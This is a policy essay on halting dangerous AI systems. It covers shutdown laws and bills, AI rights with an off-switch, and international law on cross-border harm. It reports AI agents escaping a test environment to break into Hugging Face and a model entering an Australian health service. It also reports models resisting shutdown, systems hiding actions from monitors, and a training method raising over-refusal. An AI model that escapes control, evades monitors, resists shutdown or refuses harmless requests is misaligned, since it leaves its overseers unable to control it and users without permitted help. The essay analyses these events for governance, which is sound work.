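A report may come too late. If nobody reads Claude's message until morning, the records will be gone. The hospital can avoid this by deciding in advance what the model may do, for example by letting it suspend another agent's credentials for ten minutes while the model calls an engineer. The model is then using authority people have given it, within limits they have set. AI systems already do defensive work of this kind. Perez notes that OpenAI credited Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with detecting and stopping the July intrusion.

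Published guidance helps only if models follow it. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) turned Claude's constitution into thousands of example conversations and stories, then used them to train small add-ons for models much smaller than Claude. In simulated workplaces, models with the add-ons almost entirely stopped leaking embarrassing information to reach their goals or avoid shutdown. Putting a summary of the constitution in the models' instructions worked less well. The add-ons also raised the models' refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. The result suggests that training on written principles can change behaviour, but it is weak evidence about how a model would treat another AI system it caught misbehaving.

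### Whether a system's own interests count

Some future AI systems might be able to feel, or have projects they care about. Switching off such a system might harm it, and that harm would count against doing so. Even the possibility of harm matters, just as a rescuer should take some care not to injure a person who may already be dead. But Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have all opposed legal rights for AI systems, partly because such rights could make it harder to justify switching off a dangerous one.

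Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the law could recognise AI rights and still require an off-switch. They distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and stores its weights and current state, from a kill switch, which destroys it. A suspended system can start again where it left off, so suspending it need not violate a right to continued existence. American law already allows the state to detain people for public safety through quarantine, involuntary psychiatric commitment and pretrial detention. People detained in these ways keep their rights, and they need not have done anything wrong.

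They also argue that humans would keep their right to protection from catastrophic harm, and that a court would weigh it against the system's right to continue. They think a court would permit suspension in almost every dangerous situation, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They do not claim that today's language models deserve rights, and they take no position on whether anyone should build systems that would deserve them.

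Due process normally requires notice and a fair hearing before someone loses a right, but that would be far too slow against an agent that is attacking a hospital. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court let officials seize and destroy food they judged rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could challenge the decision in court afterwards. Under a similar rule, an operator could suspend an AI system at once, and a reviewer could decide later whether to restart it. Alexander and Simon propose periodic or continual safety reviews, and suggest that a trusted AI system might carry them out.

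Reviewing a suspension would raise the same problem of evidence as ordering it. A misaligned system would have reason to exaggerate its suffering or how much it had reformed, so its testimony would not be enough to decide the case. For the system, a suspension that nobody ever reviews would differ little from deletion, so the reviewer would need the power to order a restart, and someone would have to accept the risk of carrying it out.

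## Laws and bills that require the ability to shut a system down

Few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system that is already running. Perez surveyed forty instruments on AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Four of those requirements apply to a service or to a customer's use of it. The other three, in the EU's AI Act, Viet Nam's AI law and the older of two Korean laws, apply to the running system itself.

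| Law | Trigger | Who acts | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act (2024) | Reason to suspect a risk or a breach; for general-purpose models, a request from the European Commission | Deployer, provider, national authorities, Commission | The high-risk system; the model's availability |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (2020) | Imminent harm to life or body | Any central agency makes the request; the developer, provider or user carries it out | The system |
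| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | Breach of the law's safety duties | The science minister orders; the operator obeys | The operator's provision of the system |
| China, measures on generative AI (2023) | Illegal content; a serious or uncorrected breach | Provider; regulators | The content; the service |
| China, measures on human-like AI (2026) | A major security threat; a serious or uncorrected breach | Provider; regulators | The service |
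| Viet Nam, AI law (2026) | A serious incident | Developer, provider, state agencies | The system |
| California, AI Transparency Act (2024) | A customer disables the label that marks content as AI-made | Provider, within 96 hours | That customer's use |

The proportion depends partly on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots. They all deal with users in distress, and none requires a stop. If they counted as one, the figure would be seven in 28. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as a Texas law that lets officials suspend the authorisation of an unsafe driverless vehicle.

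### Europe's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The deployer chooses the overseers, and the provider must describe the oversight measures in the system's technical documentation and instructions. This duty, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, has not yet taken effect.

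The Act does not define a safe state. A program that ranks job applicants is probably safe as soon as someone switches it off. Whether an agent that manages a hospital's prescriptions is safe after a shutdown depends on which part stopped first and what happened to any half-finished changes. Neither the Act nor any other instrument in the survey sets the order for halting a system's parts.

A national authority that evaluates a system and finds it dangerous can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of up to 15 working days. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, but no public authority can press the stop button or order a deployer to press it. This procedure is better suited to a biased hiring program than to an agent that is breaking into other companies' computers.

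Article 93(1)(c) applies to general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT and Claude. It lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision that applies to these models directly. But Article 93(1)(c) concerns a model's presence on the market, so it would not help against a model that its developer has never released, such as the research model that did most of the damage in July.

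The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers who sign it promise to withhold or withdraw a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. The code lists humans losing the ability to shut a model down as one of these systemic risks. Each developer decides whether its model's risks are acceptable.

### Korea's emergency shutdown and China's suspension powers

Korea's 2020 law gives public officials more direct power than the AI Act does. Under article 60, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

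The law does not require anyone to build the shutdown mechanism. The science minister may publish technical details of it and recommend that companies adopt them. A company could therefore have to obey a request to use a mechanism it never had to install, and it might argue that not having one is good cause for refusing. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it belongs to every agency and no particular body prepares to use it. Giving every agency the power removes one cause of delay, but it also lets the agency most inclined to see danger act alone.

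Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not close this gap. It requires operators to manage risks and respond to safety accidents, and it lets the minister order them to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The law mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research on how to implement it.

China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the model. Regulators start with warnings, published criticism and an order to correct the problem by a deadline, but they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious.

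The 2026 measures cover services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and must keep the relevant records. It must also plan in advance for ending the service safely. The duty to keep records is unusual, since most laws on stopping AI systems have no provisions on evidence. Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, which is little for a large company, but losing the service would do it serious harm. Neither set of measures is aimed at agents that write code or manage a firm's purchasing.

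None of the seven laws covers the servers, processors or power supply that an agentic system depends on, and none provides for halting a system in several places at once. They also don't specify who may restart a system or what evidence that person would need.

### What developers have promised

American companies are not required to be able to intervene in their models' activities or switch them off, as MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* notes. The executive order of June 2026 provides only for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government early access to new models. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on developers' own safety frameworks.

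These frameworks mostly concern decisions made before a model is in use. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two of its three scenarios for how competitors behave. Google DeepMind promises to judge before deployment whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to hold the model back if it is not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability until it has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI relies on containment, such as restricted permissions, against a misaligned model. None of the three frameworks contains a plan for halting a model that is already running.

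These promises leave room for development to continue, as an episode in August showed. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but it kept developing the model. The promise to halt development applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI had said only that Astra might have.

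Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard is more specific about systems in use. Developers must describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long the change would take to reach every user. The standard does not require them to build a shutdown capability.

A developer may still halt a dangerous model without having promised to, as OpenAI did in July. The frameworks are weak because a developer could leave such a model running without breaking any of them.

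### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the ability to shut a system down a legal requirement. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company has duties only if it operates such a system, offers it to others as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company with a powerful model and few customers would therefore be exempt. A company that built a large business on someone else's model might be covered, even though it could not halt the model itself. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions within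 90 days of the bill becoming law, and then every year.

A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down completely.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures for cases where there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. These include slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* presents these measures as ones companies would have to maintain, but the bill lets the Secretary decide whether to require them.

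The government could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Four kinds of event would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
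- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that nobody intended it to have.

Perez objects that the power comes too late, because it depends on a completed incident and not on imminent harm. This is a serious problem for the second kind of event, since people would already be dead. It matters less for the other three, which can occur before anyone is hurt. For example, catching a system hiding its actions from a monitor would be enough to trigger the power.

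An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then tell the company what to do. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and send Congress a report.

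A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If five days passed without an answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no date on which an order expires and no conditions for restarting the system, so a company that had fixed the fault would have no clear way to get its model back online.

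Breaking the law could bring a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue. But a company that earns $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, could in principle pay the maximum fine and keep running. The government could also ask a court to step in, which would probably be a stronger threat to a company of that size.

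### California's vetoed bill

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a developer to have the ability "to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a powerful model. A full shutdown covered the training run, the model, and every derivative of the model that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
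|---|---|---|
| When the duty begins | Before training | Once the company offers the system to others and earns enough from it |
| What the company must be able to halt | Training, the model and all derivatives under its control | Output, access, particular accounts or uses, the whole system |
| Who decides on a halt | The developer, under conditions it sets out in advance | The company or the Secretary of Homeland Security |
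| Computing providers | Need a shutdown capability in some circumstances | No separate duty |
| Records | No duty to preserve them during a shutdown | The company must preserve weights and operating records after an order |

SB 1047 would have applied earlier in a model's life, when a shutdown is most likely to work and fewest people depend on the model. It would also have made developers write down in advance what would cause them to shut a model down. But it would not have given any official the power to order a halt. Perez describes the AI Kill Switch Act as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

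Several of the largest developers fiercely opposed SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In 2025 Newsom signed a compromise, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents, but doesn't require them to be able to shut down their systems.

### The other proposals and where they stand

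On 26 November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its chances might improve in the next Congress, because House Democrats will have the majority and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post.

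Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), it would create national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous AI agents inside government and corporate networks. This approach could help the organisations that are first to encounter such an agent, as Hugging Face was in July. The AI Kill Switch Act is instead directed at companies like OpenAI. Congress had passed neither bill when Perez completed his survey in early October.

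Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI systems with certain dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that companies could face forced dissolution and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Depending on how the agency defined the ability to subvert a shutdown, the ban might cover models already on sale, because several have resisted shutdown in experiments.

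On 18 September, after the July intrusion, California Governor Newsom signed an executive order that asked for recommendations by 16 November on how to require an emergency shutdown mechanism, among other measures. The order did not require companies to install one. It raised the possibility that an independent organisation would continually check whether the mechanism worked, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Neither SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown nor the four capabilities in the federal bill include such a check.

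On 18 November, Newsom released the recommendations of a four-person expert panel. The panel recommended requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, and letting state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

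Congress could also limit what California does. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November to let states keep stricter rules, but a week later she had not published the new text. Lieu has said he would reject any federal law that prevents states from going further.

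### Objections to a compulsory kill switch

Published weights are the largest gap in both SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act. SB 1047 covered only derivatives the developer controls, and the federal bill covers only companies that run a system and offer it as a service. Neither could make a developer halt a copy on someone else's computer. The federal bill directs the Secretary to consider how developers make weights available when updating the bill's definitions, so a later rule might include open-weight models. But their developers cannot have the shutdown capability the bill requires. Applying the rule to them strictly would amount to banning publication of the most expensive models' weights, which the bill does not openly propose.

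Critics also worry about how officials would use the power to order a shutdown. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve emergencies. Lieu counters that the government already intervenes but lacks a suitable law, and that it needs "clear authority and process". He pointed to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, when the Commerce Department had to rely on export controls.

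The bill would improve on the June order, which followed no published standard. It lists the triggers, requires a report to Congress and allows an appeal. However, its definition of loss of control is very broad. Read literally, it would cover a chatbot that had learned to flatter its users, because nobody intended that goal, and an official who disliked the company could call that a covered incident. The proportionality requirement should prevent a full shutdown in such a case, but the company would have to comply with an order before contesting it. Limiting the definition to unintended goals that threaten serious harm would reduce this risk without weakening the bill much.

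Fears of a single switch that an attacker or a president could press are less convincing. Anadolu explains that the company would carry out every order itself, and the Department of Homeland Security would get no access to the company's servers. This protects against misuse, but it also means the government could do little in the first hours if the company was slow or had lost control of the system.

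Thierer also expects the law to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies would meet the government's standard and then stop trying to do better. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Supporters can reply that there is currently no standard. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in June that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", MyJoyOnline reports.

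A low standard is probably better than none, but Thierer's worry is reasonable in one respect. The federal bill requires companies to have a shutdown capability without requiring anyone to test it before an emergency. Officials don't have to check that a shutdown worked until they have ordered one. A company could therefore comply for years with a mechanism that fails the first time anyone uses it. Independent testing of the kind California is considering would deal with this problem.

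TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown would also affect businesses that depend on the model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems when writing the rules, and by requiring the company to notify its users of an order. But a pharmacy that lost its ordering system could not claim compensation under the bill, and it would have no time to prepare if the notice arrived with the shutdown.

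In a broader argument about innovation, Reason compares the bill to the approvals and paperwork it blames for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. The comparison is weak for small companies, because the bill's thresholds exclude them. For large ones, the ability to switch off a model running on their own servers should not be very expensive. Moran says AI should keep advancing while people "keep the capability to control the technology we build".

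### Testing the bill against the Hugging Face intrusion

The bill might not have applied to the July intrusion that prompted it, even if it and its rules had been in force since the start of 2026. OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered company because of its income from ChatGPT, but it had never released the model that did most of the damage. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude that model. The text also allows a wider reading, because it defines a covered system only by development cost. A company that qualifies through one product might therefore have duties for all its systems above the cost threshold.

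The exception for testing is a bigger obstacle. A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents left that environment when they reached the open internet. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence on systems that escape from a test.

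Even on the wider readings, the requirement to have a shutdown capability would have changed little, because OpenAI could already stop its tests.

The duty to report might have mattered more, depending on when the 15 days began. If OpenAI had treated the agent that reached the internet in late May as a covered incident, its report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the 15 days had started on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the agents' last activity inside Hugging Face. If they had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, the report would have been due on 4 August, after OpenAI had shut down the last version of the model that it had missed.

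An emergency order would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, so the Secretary would not have known which company to address. The bill gives the victim of an attack no duties and no formal way to request an order. Once OpenAI had identified itself, an order could still have helped, because officials would have had to verify that the shutdown was complete and might have found the missed version before 29 July.

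California's proposed reporting rule would have suited these events better, if the state counted the takeover of the internal service as a critical safety incident. Counting 48 hours from 5 July, the report would have been due on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its tests. State officials could then have asked whether the tests were safe to resume, a day before the agents regained access to the open internet.

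## What states owe and may do when a system crosses borders

In June 2026, during training and testing inside the company, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had done serious damage, Australia could have blocked its traffic but would have needed OpenAI or the American government to halt it. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the American government the power to halt a model without obliging it to protect foreigners, so any such obligation has to come from international law.

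### The duty to prevent harm in other countries

A state must not let anyone use its territory to do serious harm to another state. Lawyers call this the no-harm rule and trace it to a dispute over a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for controlling the fumes, although a private company owned the smelter. The tribunal limited the rule to serious harm that the injured state can prove by clear and convincing evidence.

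The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, stated a broader rule in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the Court concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should have warned approaching ships. The Court let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory where any direct evidence would be. A country attacked by a foreign AI agent would have the same difficulty getting direct evidence, since the most useful logs are usually on the developer's servers.

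The no-harm rule requires due diligence, meaning the effort a responsible government would make with the knowledge and resources it has. A state that makes this effort does not break the rule, even if harm still occurs.

The ICJ most recently set out the due diligence standard in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, where the judges unanimously described it as stringent. They held that a state must regulate private companies and can break its duty by failing to pass or enforce the necessary laws. What it must do depends on its capabilities, the available science, and the probability and severity of the harm. When the science is uncertain, it must follow the precautionary principle. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and courts give them great weight.

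Applying this standard to AI would be a new step, because the opinion was about the environment. The 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, fit AI more closely. They cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which is how many researchers describe advanced AI. Such activities need the state's prior authorisation, and the state must notify the countries at risk. However, the articles apply only to harm with a physical cause, so they might cover an agent that disables a water treatment plant but probably not one that copies a ministry's files.

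Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 UN members agreed to a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. Britain and Israel have since said that state practice does not yet support a binding rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of the law on cyber operations, treats the duty as binding but does not read it as requiring general preventive measures. On that view, the United States had no such duty to Australia until it learned of the intrusion. Under the climate opinion's standard, it might have had to regulate OpenAI's tests beforehand.

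### The claim that states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability and that most experts who warn of the danger do not call it high. But they consider the probability greater than zero, and they point out that people may get only one chance. Climate change is slow enough to allow some trial and error, whereas people who lose control of a system more intelligent than themselves may never regain it.

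Druzin and colleagues then apply the precautionary principle. They say it has grown from a rule of environmental law into a general principle of international law that covers any existential risk, so a state cannot wait for proof before acting. They connect it to the right to life. Human rights law requires governments not to kill people and also to protect them from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies. Druzin and colleagues argue that when a threat is grave but uncertain, precaution determines what this protection requires, so a state has to pass laws that bind AI developers before anyone can show how likely a disaster is.

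Some argue that developers and states cannot solve the problem through voluntary restraint because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, each gains by continuing development, although all would be safer if everyone slowed down. Shared legal rules would let each slow down without falling behind.

Earlier decisions support part of this argument. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger nearly two years earlier. The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life, and that states must regulate dangerous activities whether the operator is public or private. But Druzin and colleagues would extend the duty from a well-understood danger, about which the authorities had a specific warning, to one that nobody can yet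 measure.

Their use of the precautionary principle is the most doubtful part of the argument. The ICJ has never declared the principle binding under customary law, which states create by consistently following a practice they regard as obligatory. In the climate opinion, the Court used precaution to help decide how much diligence a state owes, and it had decades of agreed science showing that the danger was real. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as a nuclear war. The survey is a serious warning, but it records opinions, and a court would probably want evidence of how such a catastrophe could happen.

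A probability above zero is also too low a threshold, because a ban on AI has some chance of causing a disaster too. This is the problem of fanaticism again, and requiring specific evidence would help solve it. The July intrusion and the experiments on shutdown resistance are specific evidence that developers can lose control of agents, but not that this could lead to extinction. A duty on states to regulate tests of agents that can break into other countries' computers is therefore easier to defend than a duty to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction.

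The behaviour of states is another problem for the claim. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024, but Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not specifically address existential risk. China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty protecting the right to life. Neither China nor the United States accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so another state could not normally sue them there without their consent. Druzin and colleagues reply that ignoring a recognised human rights duty would at least damage a state's reputation.

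Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected young Portuguese applicants' climate claims against dozens of other countries partly for this reason. This limit matters little for a duty to prevent extinction, because a government that permits such a risk endangers its own people too. It matters much more in a case like the Australian intrusion, where the people at risk live abroad. The no-harm rule is a better basis for a duty in such cases.

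### When the host state cannot or will not act

Suppose copies of a misaligned agent are running in a data centre in one country and disabling hospitals in a neighbouring one. The neighbour can ask the host government to shut down the copies. A request that gives a specific warning also has a legal effect, because the host can no longer say it did not know how others were using its territory. Meanwhile, the neighbour can block traffic from the data centre and retaliate in unfriendly but lawful ways, such as refusing to sell computer chips to the host country.

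If none of this works, international law allows stronger responses in limited circumstances. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the conditions for countermeasures and necessity, and the UN Charter governs self-defence.

| Response | When a state may use it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure, which means breaking an obligation owed to the host state | The host state has broken an obligation of its own | No force; must aim to make the host comply, be proportionate and be reversible where possible; a demand to comply normally comes first |
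| Plea of necessity | A grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest, and no other means will avert it | Must not seriously harm another state's essential interests; unavailable to a state that contributed to the emergency |
| Force in self-defence | An armed attack occurs or, on a wider view, is imminent | Must be necessary and proportionate; the state must report it to the UN Security Council |

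The rules on countermeasures do not fit well when an agent acts for no state. A private company's conduct counts as the host state's own only if officials instructed, directed or controlled it, so the neighbour usually has to show that the host failed to exercise due diligence. It can show this if the host ignored the request to shut the system down. But if the host tried everything it reasonably could and the shutdown failed, the host has broken no obligation, and the neighbour may not take countermeasures. When countermeasures are allowed, disabling the servers for a day is easier to justify than destroying the model's weights, because the host can restart a server.

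Necessity fits better because it does not require anyone to have done wrong. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. After attempts to salvage the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No state protested, and the International Law Commission treats the episode as an example of necessity. The episode resembles an emergency caused by a rogue AI system in that the danger came from private property and Liberia, the flag state, could not end it.

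Courts apply the conditions strictly, however. Hungary abandoned its part of a dam project with Czechoslovakia because, it said, the dams would cause an ecological disaster. The ICJ rejected its plea of necessity in 1997 because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways of dealing with them. A plea based on the fear that a foreign model might escape during training would probably fail for the same reasons. If hospitals are already failing, the danger is imminent, but the neighbour would still have to show that disconnecting them from the internet would not protect the patients. It might also lose the plea if one of its own companies had published the model's weights. Even if the plea succeeds, the neighbour may still have to pay for the damage it does, like a private party that acts out of necessity.

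Self-defence is the hardest of the three to apply. The ICJ reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, so data theft would not qualify, though a cyber operation that killed hundreds of patients might. The Court has also tended to look for a state behind the attack. The United States and some of its allies claim a right to strike armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them, but other states dispute this. The states that accept this right have had in mind groups with commanders who intend to attack, whereas a misaligned agent may have neither a commander nor any hostile purpose.

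Force must also be necessary. If other copies of the system were running elsewhere, bombing one data centre would achieve little, so the copies would make the system hard to stop and also weaken the legal case for force.

A state that has been harmed must still respect other states' sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions in the Corfu Channel, Britain swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, arguing that it needed to secure evidence. The ICJ held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. A government that broke into a foreign developer's servers to copy logs could face a similar objection.

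The UN Security Council could avoid many of these difficulties. It can order a state to act once it finds a threat to international peace, without deciding whether anyone has broken the law. But the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, can each veto its decisions.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers want states to act much earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival powers can deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would first disrupt the project covertly, and might eventually attack its data centres.

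They reason that rivals would have cause to fear such a project because success could let one state dominate the others and failure could release a system that nobody controls. They believe states already have the means of sabotage, so some deterrence exists without any agreement. To make this deterrence more stable, they recommend that governments make clear what would provoke sabotage, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections.

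Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack everyone would notice, whereas sabotage is meant to prevent progress a rival can largely hide. Jason Ross Arnold makes the related objection that visible signs such as chip purchases may not reveal an important advance in software, and may make a harmless project look dangerous.

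False alarms could become likely over time. If two rivals each have a 5% chance every year of mistaking a harmless project for a forbidden one, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten years is about 64%. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied to critics that deterrence does not need perfectly clear limits, and that governments can reduce the uncertainty by talking to each other. This is a fair point about deterring a deliberate bid for dominance, but it applies less to preventing an attack based on a mistake.

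The proposal also has little basis in law. Training a model does not in itself violate any general rule of international law, so it would not entitle a rival to take countermeasures. A project that may become dangerous in two years is not yet an imminent peril or an armed attack. The UN Charter also prohibits threatening force as well as using it.

Sabotage might also make a misaligned AI system harder to shut down, because a state that feared sabotage would have reason to hide its data centres and keep copies of its models in several places. Deterrence would not help once a system had escaped, since threatening its developers would not stop the copies already running abroad.

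### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents in September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost the same. The American version refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises another exchange "by" November, while the Chinese version says "in" November. Neither statement commits either government to halt a system that the other government reports.

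A channel between governments could still be useful under the rules on state responsibility. If Chinese officials told Washington that an American AI agent was attacking a Chinese hospital, the American government would then know about the attack, and its duty of due diligence depends on that knowledge. Washington could also explain that the attack was an accident before China treated it as an act of war.

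Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the US-China AI dialogue and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. He made no commitment to limit the technology, World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* notes.

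According to EconoTimes, a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, either country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

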